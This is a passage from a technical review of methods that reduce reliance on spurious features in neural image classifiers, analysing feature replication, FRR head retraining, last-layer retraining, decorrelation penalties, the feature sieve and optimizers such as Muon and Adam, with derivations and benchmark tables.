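$$u(x) = \phi\,W^\top u(x)$$

for every training example. The layer then varies in at most $k$ directions, because the right side depends on $k$ numbers. With one output, as in the coloured-digit network, all 32 units would be multiples of the same number and every pair would correlate at +1 or −1. The second stage therefore pushes the layer towards more redundancy, not less, although the repeated quantity can be a mixture of colour and shape.

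### Does FRR give both features equal weight?

Proposition 3.2 of the preprint covers heads that classify every possible example in the toy distribution correctly. It states that the one with the smallest penalty gives colour and shape the same effective weight, regardless of the number of colour copies. The proof in the appendix contains an error, but a corrected calculation gives the same result.

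Let $a$ be the effective weight of colour and $b$ that of shape, so that the output is $z = a x_1 + b x_2$. Each feature has a mean square of $13/12$. The preprint computes the average of $z x_1$ as $\tfrac{13}{12}a$, which would be right if the average of $x_1x_2$ were zero. But both features contain the label, and the average of $x_1x_2$ is 1. The correct value is

$$\mathbb E[z x_1] = \tfrac{13}{12}a + b .$$

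The best linear decoder multiplies the output by $\mathbb E[z x_1]/V$ to recover colour, where

$$V = \mathbb E[z^2] = \tfrac{13}{12}(a^2+b^2) + 2ab .$$

Its expected squared error on a colour unit is

$$\frac{13}{12} - \frac{\left(\tfrac{13}{12}a+b\right)^2}{V} = \frac{25}{144}\cdot\frac{b^2}{V},$$

and by symmetry the error on the shape unit is $\tfrac{25}{144}\,a^2/V$. The feature with the smaller effective weight has the larger error. If colour has the larger weight, raising $b$ towards $a$ increases $V$ and lowers the error on shape, until the two errors meet at $a=b$. Both are then $1/24$, and no other positive weights give a smaller maximum.

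This calculation minimizes the largest of the expected errors. The penalty in the proposition is instead the largest squared error on each example, averaged over the examples. This average is never smaller than the largest expected error, so it is at least $1/24$. At equal weights the decoder reconstructs both features as $(x_1+x_2)/2$. The two errors are then $(x_1-x_2)/2$ and its negative, which have the same size on every example, so the average is exactly $1/24$. Equal weights are therefore also optimal for the stated penalty. Addepalli and colleagues make the same claims for FRR in the abstract of the 2023 conference version as in the preprint.

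In the toy distribution, the head ends up with equal weights even if $\lambda$ is very small, as long as training lasts long enough. Larger weights bring the cross-entropy loss arbitrarily close to zero in any direction that separates the classes, but the penalty depends only on the direction, so the penalty alone eventually determines which of these directions the head takes. With a limited number of steps, the head stops somewhere between the ordinary solution and the equal-weight one.

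### The choice of norm

The result depends on taking the largest error. If the penalty added up the squared errors of all the units, each copy of colour would count again. For $d$ copies the total would be proportional to $(d\,b^2 + a^2)/V$, and the best ratio $r=a/b$ solves

$$r^2 - \tfrac{13}{12}(d-1)\,r - d = 0 .$$

$r$ rises from 1 with one copy to about 5.28 with five, which is even more lopsided than the maximum-margin head. This is because minimizing the total squared error amounts to finding the layer's first principal component, which five copies of colour dominate. When colour becomes unrelated to the label, this head is 68.9% accurate, compared with 70% for the maximum-margin head and 100% for equal weights.

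The table compares four heads on a layer with five colour units and one shape unit.

| Effective weights (colour : shape) | Largest expected squared error | Sum over the six units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.042 | 0.250 |
| 5 : 1 | 0.114 | 0.136 |
| 5.28 : 1 | 0.116 | 0.136 |
| Colour only | 0.160 | 0.160 |

Summing absolute errors is even worse. If a head uses colour alone, moving a little weight to shape makes the output recover shape slightly better and each colour unit slightly less well. The error on a single colour unit rises by more than the error on shape falls, so with two or more copies of colour, the head that minimises the summed error ignores shape completely.

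Addepalli and colleagues used both norms in their experiments. They used the largest error for the stacked digits and photographs. On DomainBed, a benchmark of photographs and drawings from different sources, they searched over settings that included the sum of absolute errors and two versions of the largest error. The mechanism in the proposition cannot explain any gain from FRR with the summed norm.

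Even when it uses the largest error, FRR removes the effect of the number of copies but only part of the effect of scale. Suppose the layer has one colour unit, $s\,x_1$, with $s$ times the usual range, and one ordinary shape unit. The error on the colour unit is $s$ times as large, and the two errors are equal when $a = s\,b$. FRR then gives colour $s$ times the effective weight of shape, while the maximum-margin head gives it $s^2$ times. For $s=\sqrt5$, the ratio is 2.2 to 1 with FRR and 5 to 1 with the maximum-margin head.

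For an ordinary head, five copies of colour and one unit with $\sqrt5$ times the range are equivalent. FRR lowers the ratio from 5 to 1 in the first case, but only from 5 to 2.2 in the second. Applying FRR to two such layers would be a simple way to check whether it works as the theory predicts. Rescaling each unit to the same variance before computing the penalty should remove the remaining effect of scale.

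### Results on known features

On the coloured digits, the head-only stage raised accuracy on random backgrounds from 59.1% to 64.9%, while in-distribution accuracy fell from 99.9% to 99.6%. The output's average correlation fell from 0.81 to 0.71 with the colour units and rose from 0.61 to 0.65 with the shape units. The counts stayed at 26 colour units and 4 shape units because the layer was frozen.

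So the head shifted weight from colour to shape, as intended. If the ratio of the two correlations is a rough guide to the ratio of effective weights, the colour-to-shape ratio fell from about 1.3 to about 1.1. That is close to the equal weights of the proposition, which would have removed every error in the toy distribution, yet the real network still misclassified more than a third of the test images. Evidently, either the network has other problems, such as noise in the units or unfamiliar background colours, or the weights are less equal than the correlations suggest.

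For the stacked digits and photographs, accuracy from photographs alone was 51.92% after standard training and 52.73% after an ordinary refit of the head. Fitting the head with FRR for the same 20 epochs raised it to 59.13%. A head fitted to shuffled digits reached 65.1%, so FRR closed about half of the gap without using any shuffled pairs.

Addepalli and colleagues also tried a simpler penalty, $\|WW^\top - I\|$, which pushes the head's weights towards orthogonality. It gave only 52.87%, so making the head easier to invert in general is not enough. A linear map from 1,024 units to ten outputs cannot be inverted everywhere, but FRR only requires that the combinations of unit values in the training data be recoverable from the outputs.

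The next table gives the accuracy from photographs after different versions of the second stage, averaged over five runs.

| Second stage | Starting from an ordinary retrained head | Starting from an FRR head |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 59.1% |
| All layers, cross-entropy | 53.3% | 61.8% |
| Layers below the head, cross-entropy | 53.7% | 63.7% |
| All layers, with FRR | 54.1% | 62.1% |
| Layers below the head, with FRR | 60.0% | 68.1% |

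The full method scored 16.2 points higher than standard training. Freezing the head added about 6 points from either starting point when the loss included the penalty, and 2 points or less when it did not.

Much of the gain from the second stage came from better photograph features. A new head fitted with shuffled digits reached 77.35% accuracy from photographs after both stages, up from 65.1% before them, an improvement that reweighting fixed copies cannot produce.

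The design of this experiment suggests another explanation. The decoder gives each photograph unit a fixed combination of the ten outputs as its target, and the digits alone are enough to make those outputs almost perfectly accurate. The photograph network therefore has to predict from the photograph what the digit has already determined, so the digit half in effect supervises the photograph half. If the head and decoder can also change, they can adapt to poor photograph units instead. This supervision would improve the photograph features even if neither half contained any copies, but it requires two separate networks, because a single network could meet the same targets by using the digit for every unit.

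*A Closer Look at Model Adaptation using Feature Distortion and Simplicity Bias* (2023) also supports the order of the two stages. It compares remedies for simplicity bias on synthetic stacked images, applying them either while fitting the head or while tuning the whole network afterwards. Moving a remedy to the later stage lowered accuracy under distribution shift at all three levels of correlation tested, by up to 4% for one method. The paper's proposed explanation, which again does not involve the number of copies, is that a good head steers the later tuning in a direction that preserves complex features.

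### Results on DomainBed

DomainBed contains five datasets, each with images from several domains. A network trains on all but one of a dataset's domains and is tested on the one left out. Addepalli and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and chose their settings using only data from the training domains.

| Dataset | Standard training | FRR, head only | FRR, both stages | SWAD | SWAD with FRR |
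|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 89.2 |
| VLCS | 77.5 | 76.6 | 77.6 | 79.1 | 80.0 |
| OfficeHome | 66.5 | 68.4 | 69.4 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| TerraIncognita | 46.1 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
| DomainNet | 40.9 | 44.2 | 45.1 | 46.5 | 46.2 |
| Average | 63.3 | 65.7 | 66.8 | 66.9 | 67.9 |

SWAD averages the network's weights over many training steps. FRR raised average accuracy across the five datasets by 3.5 points without SWAD and by 1 point with it. TerraIncognita, a dataset of wildlife photographs from fixed cameras at different locations, accounts for nearly half of the first gain and about 70% of the second. With SWAD, FRR slightly lowered accuracy on two of the datasets.

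A linear decoder with its own weights worked best, averaging 69.3% in the head-only stage on PACS, OfficeHome and TerraIncognita. A two-layer decoder and a decoder that shared the head's weights both averaged 67.6%. Addepalli and colleagues suggest that a deeper decoder can recover complex features from very little information in the outputs, so training pushes the head less toward using those features.

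These results are evidence that FRR can improve accuracy under realistic shifts, but they provide little evidence about the role of copying. Nobody counted copies in these networks or showed that accuracy improved more on datasets with more unequal copying. The comparison also lacks a control network that received the same extra training of the head and lower layers with cross-entropy alone. That control gained less than 2 points over standard training on the stacked images, but it could do better or worse on these datasets.

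Another method, DAFT, gave gains of a similar kind by using the fragility of colour features. According to Netrapalli, these features are fragile as well as replicated. Small, deliberately chosen changes to the images reduced the accuracy of a network that used colour from 99% to 53%, while one that used shape fell only to 85%. DAFT retrains the head on adversarially altered inputs with the lower layers frozen, then trains another network on the retrained network's predictions. DAFT averaged 66.9 on DomainBed, FRR averaged 67.9, and the two combined averaged 68.4. A head can therefore come to rely less on a simple feature for reasons unrelated to how many units carry it.

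### An outside test on the coloured digits

Venkataramani, Dutta and colleagues (2024) came closest to testing FRR independently when they used the coloured digits to evaluate their own method in *Causal Feature Alignment*. The supplement describes how they recreated the dataset, but their figures for standard training and for FRR match the original ones exactly, including the unit counts and correlations. A second training run would almost certainly have produced small differences, so they probably copied these figures from the earlier paper instead of replicating the experiment.

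Their own method leaves the original head unchanged. After standard training, they made foreground masks for 5% of the training images and tuned the lower layers so that a full image produced nearly the same unit values as its foreground alone. Accuracy on random backgrounds then rose from 59.1% to 99.2%, even though the head was the same one that had relied on colour.

The published table lists 30 colour units and no shape units for this network, which is puzzling because the output correlates at 0.72 with shape and only 0.19 with colour. The two counts may be swapped. If so, the tuning replaced the colour copies with shape copies, and the network became accurate while remaining highly redundant. This would fit the view that the harm comes from which feature the network copies, not from redundancy itself. But the masks directly taught the network to ignore the background, so it should have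 become accurate however many units tracked shape.

Venkataramani and colleagues also built a version of the dataset with smaller digits to study how the size of the spurious feature affects the network. The results printed for this version repeat those of a different dataset, so they provide no evidence about feature replication.

### Last-layer retraining

A new head trained on better data can also recover accuracy without a special penalty. Rosenfeld and colleagues had used some data from the test domain. Kirichenko and colleagues instead used held-out data with equal numbers of examples from every *group*, meaning every combination of label and spurious feature. For Waterbirds, that gives as many waterbirds on land as on water. Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), amounts to logistic regression on frozen units. It reduced a large ImageNet network's reliance on texture in minutes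 on a single graphics processor.

In the same year, *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* found that the features learned by standard training were highly competitive with those from methods designed to resist spurious correlations. Architecture and pretraining had a large effect on feature quality, and with good choices of both, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds reached 97%.

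Last-layer retraining requires examples that break the correlation and someone who knows what the spurious feature is and can label it. FRR was designed to avoid both requirements. A dataset of only white swans and black bears has no examples that break the correlation, so selecting or reweighting its images cannot balance it. Even when such examples exist, retraining may need many of them. When Venkataramani and colleagues reduced the held-out set for Waterbirds from 20% to 10% of the size of the training set, accuracy fell from 92% to 75%.

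The method also assumes that the layer contains the core feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar point out that this assumption has little theoretical support. In their exclusive-or model, the shortcut suppresses the core feature, so a new head could use almost none of it.

### Why retraining the head helps

Retraining sometimes seemed to help even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. This would be hard to explain under the replication hypothesis, since a head fitted to the same copies with the same correlation should rely on them just as heavily. In December 2025, Hill and colleagues published a detailed attempt to explain the effect.

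They first suspected a combination of neural collapse and the maximum margin. During standard training, the examples of each class might collapse to a single point dominated by the largest group, which would bias the head. Held-out examples would not have collapsed, so a maximum-margin head fitted to them might be fairer. In the replication hypothesis, by contrast, the maximum margin causes the bias.

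The experiments did not support this idea. Hill and colleagues used pretrained networks on two image datasets, Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs of CelebA, and two text datasets, CivilComments and MultiNLI. Collapse did not occur even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. The retrained heads were also far from the maximum-margin solution after ten times the usual number of steps.

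The smallest margin on the held-out data also did not predict accuracy on the test data well, based on correlations computed for each group.

| Dataset | Correlation between a group's margin and its test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.27 to 0.29 |
| CelebA | 0.46 to 0.53 |
| CivilComments | −0.14 to 0.06 |
| MultiNLI | 0.21 to 0.50 |

This test is weaker than the one on convergence. It covers three random seeds, and the paper's margin ignores misclassified examples and is not divided by the size of the weights. The margin can therefore grow because all the weights grow, even if the decision boundary does not change.

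Hill and colleagues then varied the *group ratio*, the size of the minority groups divided by the size of the majority groups, from 0.05 to 1. They varied it separately for the original training and for the retraining of the head, and kept the total amount of data in each stage constant. For a fair comparison, they included the held-out data in the training of the networks without a retrained head.

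Retraining the head clearly helped only when the held-out data had a higher group ratio than the training data, and it did harm when the ratio was lower. A network with a retrained head had about the same worst-group accuracy as one trained entirely at the group ratio used to retrain the head. Across settings, the two accuracies correlated above 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments, and less strongly on the other two datasets. On MultiNLI, however, worst-group accuracy fell when the groups approached equal size.

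The earlier gains from unbalanced data had similar causes. On Waterbirds, the held-out images came from the validation set, which is better balanced than the training set. On CelebA and CivilComments, a poor method of balancing the classes had weakened the original network, which left more room for improvement. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network gets wrong. Many of these belong to the minority groups, so the method balances the groups without group labels.

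### Group balance and the number of copies

These findings weaken the original replication hypothesis, which assumes that training reaches a maximum-margin head. On the benchmarks researchers most often use to study spurious correlations, training does not reach one in any normal amount of time. The argument about the first gradient step still holds, and it predicts a tilt long before the head approaches that limit.

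The importance of balance is also compatible with copying. In the earlier noise-free example with exceptions, a group ratio of $g$ means that the spurious feature agrees with the label in a fraction $p = 1/(1+g)$ of the examples. With $d$ copies, the ratio of spurious to core weight after the first step is then

$$d\,(2p-1) = d\,\frac{1-g}{1+g}.$$

The value at which the spurious weight later levels off becomes $\tfrac12\ln(1/g)$, for any number of copies.

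| Group ratio | First step, one copy | First step, five copies | Late spurious weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.90 | 4.52 | 1.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.82 | 4.09 | 1.15 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 | 3.33 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1.67 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A head gets the exceptions wrong when the first-step ratio is above 1. This doesn't happen at any of these group ratios with a single copy, but with five copies it happens at all of them except perfect balance. The reason is that copies multiply the effect of an imbalance in the data.

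Retraining on balanced data would therefore work in this model whether or not the layer contained extra copies of the spurious feature, so its success cannot confirm the hypothesis. The hypothesis predicts the failure of retraining on equally unbalanced data, but so does any other account in which the frozen layer and the correlation determine the head. Hill and colleagues leave open how better balance changes the weights that a head gives to core and spurious features.

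One addition to their design could answer the question. For each group ratio, a researcher could fit one head to the original layer and another to a layer in which a single unit replaces each set of copies. If the number of copies matters, merging them should help most at a ratio of 0.05 and make no difference at a ratio of 1. A third head, fitted to merged units scaled to match the copies' original total strength, would separate the effect of the number of copies from that of scale.

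Whitening the frozen layer would be a less precise version of this experiment. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) reports that whitening helps linear classifiers on frozen layers. Whitening removes both the advantage of exact copies and differences in scale, so an improvement could come from either change.

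## Changing training so that fewer copies form

Other methods change how the whole network trains instead of refitting the head. Some make its units less repetitive, and others make it learn a wider range of features. A network can meet either goal without meeting the other. For example, it can lose 20 of its colour units without gaining any for shape, or learn shape while keeping all its colour units.

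### Penalties on correlated units

The most direct approach is to penalize units that vary together. Cogswell, Ahmed and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing Overfitting in Deep Networks by Decorrelating Representations*, introduced DeCov for this purpose, though their aim was to reduce overfitting. For each batch of training examples, DeCov computes the covariance $C_{ij}$ of every pair of units in a layer and adds a multiple of

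$$\mathcal L_{\text{DeCov}} = \tfrac12\sum_{i\ne j} C_{ij}^2$$

to the loss. The sum leaves out each unit's own variance, because Cogswell and colleagues saw no reason to keep the range of the units small.

This gives the network an easy way around the penalty. If $d$ exact copies of colour have a total variance of $S$, their penalty is

$$\tfrac12\Big(1-\frac1d\Big)S^2 .$$

The covariance penalty is close to $S^2/2$ when the total variance $S$ is split evenly across many copies, but zero if one unit has all of it. A network could therefore replace 25 copies of colour with one colour unit that has five times the range. The maximum-margin head would then give colour the same effective weight as before, so removing the extra copies would not change accuracy under a shift.

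Another problem is that a shape unit looks much like one more colour unit when colour and shape agree in the training data. The table shows four possible two-unit layers for the toy distribution, each with a maximum-margin head.

| Units in the layer | DeCov penalty | Accuracy when colour is unrelated to the label |
|---|---|---|
| Colour and colour | 1.17 | 50% |
| Colour and shape | 1.00 | 100% |
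| Colour and an irrelevant property | 0 | 50% |
| Colour + shape and colour − shape | 0 | 100% |

Replacing the second colour unit with a shape unit lowers the penalty by only 15%, while replacing it with an irrelevant unit removes the penalty. A decorrelated layer can therefore lack the core feature. It can also contain both features, as in the last row, but its penalty is no lower than that of the layer in the row above.

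Cogswell and colleagues ran one test of DeCov under a distribution shift. Each image showed two handwritten digits, and the network had to classify both. In training, a left digit from 0 to 4 always appeared with a right digit from 5 to 9, so each digit gave some information about the other. In the test images, the two digits were unrelated. DeCov raised accuracy from 96.75% to 97.99% on the right digit and from 97.94% to 98.74% on the left. The right digit was easier to guess from its neighbour, so its larger gain suggests that the network came to rely less on the neighbour. But the two gains differ by less than half a percentage point, and this network had to learn both digits, unlike a network that can ignore shape.

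When AlexNet was trained on ImageNet, the DeCov penalty was highest without regularization, lower with dropout and much lower with DeCov, and overfitting decreased along with it. The penalty measures covariance across the whole layer, not the copies of each feature. The other accuracy gains were on new images similar to the training images. Accuracy rose from 75.2% to 79.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 38.5% to 40.3% on CIFAR-100, where dropout alone reached 43.6%. However, DeCov may not remove much redundancy, since it had almost no effect in Nanda and colleagues' tests.

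*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, a workshop paper by Joshi, Shah and Verma (2025), tries to reduce simplicity bias by penalising correlations between units, to make different units learn different features. It tests the penalty on a custom dataset. In data like the toy distribution, such a penalty would have the same difficulty as DeCov, because a colour unit and a shape unit correlate at 0.92.

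### The feature sieve

Training can also suppress simple features before they reach a network's later layers, instead of penalizing similar units. Tiwari and Shenoy (2023), in *Overcoming Simplicity Bias in Deep Networks using a Feature Sieve*, start from the idea that networks compute simple features early, and that these features then spread through the deeper layers and make complex features harder to learn. This is close to the replication hypothesis, but it concerns how a feature spreads across layers, not how many units carry it within one layer.

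The sieve is a small auxiliary network attached to an intermediate layer. While the main network trains as usual, the sieve adds two steps:

1. *Identify.* The auxiliary network learns to predict the label from the intermediate layer. Its gradient does not reach the main network, so it can only use features that are already there.
2. *Erase.* At regular intervals, training freezes the auxiliary network and adjusts the layers before it until it gives every class the same probability.

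The position and depth of the auxiliary network control how complex the erased features can be. Tiwari and Shenoy choose both by accuracy on a validation set. To see how much this choice matters, they used two datasets in which a simple and a complex feature each predict the label perfectly. Each dataset has two classes, so chance accuracy is 50%. In the validation images, they randomized the feature they wanted the network to ignore, and in the test images they randomized each feature in turn.

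| Training | Accuracy with the simple feature randomized | Accuracy with the complex feature randomized |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits, standard | 57.0% | 92.2% |
| Coloured digits, sieve set to keep shape | 99.5% | 58.1% |
| Coloured digits, sieve set to keep colour | 52.4% | 99.6% |
| Digits with vehicles, standard | 58.1% | 100% |
| Digits with vehicles, sieve set to keep vehicles | 62.4% | 48.9% |
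| Digits with vehicles, sieve set to keep digits | 47.2% | 99.8% |

On the coloured digits, the sieve made the network rely almost entirely on shape instead of colour. On the stacked images, it removed the network's reliance on the digit, the simple feature, but the network did not properly learn the complex one, and accuracy from the vehicles rose by only about four points.

Tiwari and Shenoy also fitted linear classifiers to each layer to see which features they could recover. After standard training on the stacked images, the classifiers could partly recover the vehicle from early layers, but much less well from later ones. The sieve made the vehicle easier to recover from the later layers. This kind of test shows whether a feature is present but doesn't reveal how many copies there are, because a classifier can read colour from one clean unit as easily as from 26.

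The sieve also improved accuracy on two sets of photographs. In BAR, which shows human activities, the background always fits the activity in the training images, such as rocks with climbing, and never does in the test images. With validation images taken from the training distribution, test accuracy was 65.8% with the sieve and 35.3% with standard training. The sieve may not account for all of this difference, because its networks started from pretrained weights, and standard training after self-supervised pretraining reached 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that ordinary networks tend to misclassify, the sieve raised accuracy from 24.9% to 40.0%.

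### Training a model to differ from a simple one

Another method uses a deliberately simple model as an example of what to avoid. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan (2024), in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in Deep Learning for Improved OOD Generalization and Robustness*, propose that the spurious features in many datasets are simple features that still predict the label. They first train a simple model $M_s$, such as a linear classifier or a shallow convolutional network, to capture these features. They then train the final model $M$ to minimize

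$$\text{average loss} + \lambda\, I(M; M_s \mid Y).$$

The second term is the *conditional mutual information*, which measures how much one model's prediction reveals about the other's once the label $Y$ is known. Both models can be right without penalty, so the term mainly discourages shared mistakes.

The method therefore needs a simple model that makes mistakes. If the final model gives exactly the same answers as a simple model that is wrong on 10% of each class, the penalty is 0.47 bits. The penalty falls to 0.08 bits if the simple model is wrong on 1% of each class, and to zero if it is always right, as a colour model would be on the swans and bears. In practice, the method uses a smooth approximation that also counts differences in confidence. This may explain why networks trained with it used both features on a version of Shah and colleagues' slabs, where each feature predicts the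 label perfectly.

The penalty depends only on the models' outputs, so it limits effective weights regardless of how many copies a feature has. For a linear model with one core and one spurious feature, a theorem in the 2023 preprint gives the ratio of weights when the limit is strict enough to matter:

$$\frac{|W_{\text{core}}|}{|W_{\text{spurious}}|} = \frac1c\cdot\frac{\sigma_{\text{spurious}}}{\sigma_{\text{core}}}.$$

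Here the $\sigma$ are the features' noise levels, and a smaller $c$ means a stricter limit. With equal noise, $c=1$ gives equal weights and $c=0.1$ gives the spurious feature a tenth of the core feature's weight. Fifty extra copies of the spurious feature would not change either ratio. But the theorem assumes that the simple model has picked the spurious feature.

The main test used coloured digits in which colour matched the label in 80% to 90% of the training images. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so predictions based on shape alone could be at most 75% accurate. When colour matched the label in only 10% of the test images, standard training scored 16.4% and the new method 68.9%. When colour matched in 90% of them, standard training scored 88.6% and the new method 69.2%. On tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data, the new method raised tumour detection accuracy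 from 66.5% to 77.9%, though results varied by several points between runs.

The method hardly improved worst-group accuracy on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan found that gender, the spurious feature in this dataset, was not much simpler than hair colour, the feature the model should use. A simple model therefore cannot separate the two.

### Optimizers that learn features at more even rates

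The optimizer also affects which features a network learns, even without an added penalty. The Muon optimizer updates each weight matrix as a whole. It averages the gradient over recent steps to get a matrix $G=USV^\top$, which combines perpendicular directions of different sizes, and replaces $G$ with an approximation of $UV^\top$, in which every direction has size 1.

Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare gradient descent with a simplified version of Muon in a linear network with two layers. Let $s_k$ be the strength of feature $k$ in the data and $\sigma_k(t)$ its strength in the network at time $t$. Starting from very small weights,

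$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{d\sigma_k}{dt}=2\sigma_k(s_k-\sigma_k), \qquad \text{simplified Muon: } \sigma_k(t)=\min(t^2,\,s_k).$$

Gradient descent learns a feature of strength 4 about four times as fast as one of strength 1. With simplified Muon, both features grow at the same rate until the weaker one is fully learned at $t=1$. The stronger one is fully learned at $t=2$.

The same idea applies to a head on a layer with 26 colour units and 4 shape units of equal strength. The first step of gradient descent gives colour 6.5 times the effective weight of shape. If the two features change the outputs in perpendicular directions, an update with directions of equal size lowers this ratio to $\sqrt{26}:\sqrt4$, or about 2.5 to 1. With a single output, the gradient has only one direction and the ratio stays at 6.5. Muon can therefore reduce colour's advantage, but 26 copies still have the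 same effect as one unit with $\sqrt{26}$ times the range.

Muon helps when the spurious feature is dominant. In *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025) trained networks on digits whose colour matched the label in 99% of the images and accounted for the strongest patterns of variation. Networks trained with Muon classified digits with mismatched colours more accurately than those trained with two optimizers that lack its equalizing step, especially early in training. On images of stacked digits and vehicles, where the digit matched the label 95% of the time, Muon had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD throughout training. A new head fitted to balanced data also did much better on features learned with Muon. Adam eventually performed about as well as Muon on this dataset and better on MultiNLI, a text dataset.

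Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite when the core feature was dominant. They added a single pixel to each handwritten digit, in a position that depended on the label, and measured each network's best accuracy on digits without it. SGD did better than Muon when the pixel was faint but worse when it was bright. Linear classifiers could recover both the digit and the pixel from the last hidden layer under either optimizer, so the difference in accuracy came from how strongly the networks used each feature.

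The pixel is also the simpler feature, since its position alone gives the label, yet SGD favoured the digit as long as the pixel was faint. This is evidence against the idea that simplicity alone determines how much of a layer encodes a feature.

Making the feature weights more even can raise or lower out-of-distribution accuracy, depending on which feature had more effective weight before. Suppose the spurious feature in the toy distribution reverses after training. Accuracy is then 0% if the spurious feature has three times the effective weight of the core feature, 50% if the weights are equal, and 100% if the core feature has three times the weight. Making the weights equal therefore gains 50 points in the first case and loses 50 in the last.

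### Fewer copies and more varied features

A comparison of Adam with plain gradient descent comes closest to showing how copies change with the training method. In *The Rich and the Simple*, Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a layer of 100 ReLU units on data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two. The best decision boundary for this data is bent and uses two features. With gradient descent, nearly all the units aligned with one axis, in two opposite directions, and the network used only one feature. With Adam, the units aligned with three directions and the network used both features.

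Adam spread the copies over more features here but did not prevent copying, since 100 units still shared three directions. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a bent boundary of this kind has a lower error than the straight one. Adam also had higher worst-group accuracy than SGD on Waterbirds and three other benchmarks, but the researchers did not trace these gains to the directions of individual units.

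Less redundancy can also accompany worse accuracy. Dragutinović and colleagues trained a linear network to translate between seven input formats and seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 possible pairs. Every pair followed the same rule. When trained with SGD, the network learned a shared hidden layer of rank 4, so its 64 hidden units redundantly encoded the structure common to all pairs. It also handled the pairs missing from training. Simplified Muon produced a hidden layer with a much higher effective rank, and that network failed on the missing pairs.

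The table compares what the studies measured inside their networks with what happened to accuracy.

| Change to training | Measured inside the network | Accuracy under a shift |
|---|---|---|
| DeCov | Total covariance, which fell | Small gain on pairs of digits |
| Feature sieve | Which features each layer contains | Large gain on coloured digits, small gain on stacked images |
| Penalty for resembling a simple model | Dependence between two models' outputs | Large gain on coloured digits, little on CelebA |
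| Adam instead of gradient descent | Directions of the units in a small network | Gains on several benchmarks |
| Muon instead of SGD | Which features are present, and rank in a linear network | Gain or loss, depending on the data |

None of these studies counted the copies of each feature before and after the change in training and also measured the same network's accuracy under a shift. DeCov is the only method in the table that directly targets redundancy. The sieve and the simple-model penalty target particular features, and could have produced their gains even if the new features had as many copies as the old ones.

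### When nobody knows which feature will fail

If colour and shape agree in every training picture, none of these methods can determine which will remain predictive after a shift. Vasudeva, Shahabi and Sharan accept that no learning rule can handle every kind of shift, and they present avoiding simple features as one reasonable assumption. The benchmarks suit this assumption because their spurious features are mostly simple ones, such as colour, background and texture.

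Relying on several features can limit the worst-case loss even when it is unknown which feature will survive. In the toy distribution, if one feature merely loses its link to the label, equal weights give 100% accuracy whichever feature it is. If one feature reverses, equal weights give 50% whichever feature it is, which improves the worst case but not the average.

The results on coloured digits support only part of this reply. The simple-model penalty raised the lower of the two test accuracies from 16.4% to 68.9%, but lowered accuracy by 19.4 points when colour remained reliable. With the penalty, accuracy barely changed when the colours did, so the network had almost stopped using colour rather than relying on both colour and shape. The tests did not include a shift in which shape became unreliable.

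A test with images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another gives better evidence of actual spreading. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape rose from 38.6% with standard training to 51.8% with the simple-model penalty. With the penalty, the network therefore used the two features about equally often, although this test measures preference, not the accuracy lost when one feature fails.

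Tiwari and Shenoy measured accuracy when each feature failed separately. On the coloured digits, the lower of the two accuracies was 57.0% with standard training and 58.1% with the sieve set to keep shape. On the stacked images, the sieve lowered it from 58.1% to 48.9%. The sieve shifted the risk from one feature's failure to the other's, which is useful only if the validation images show which feature to keep.
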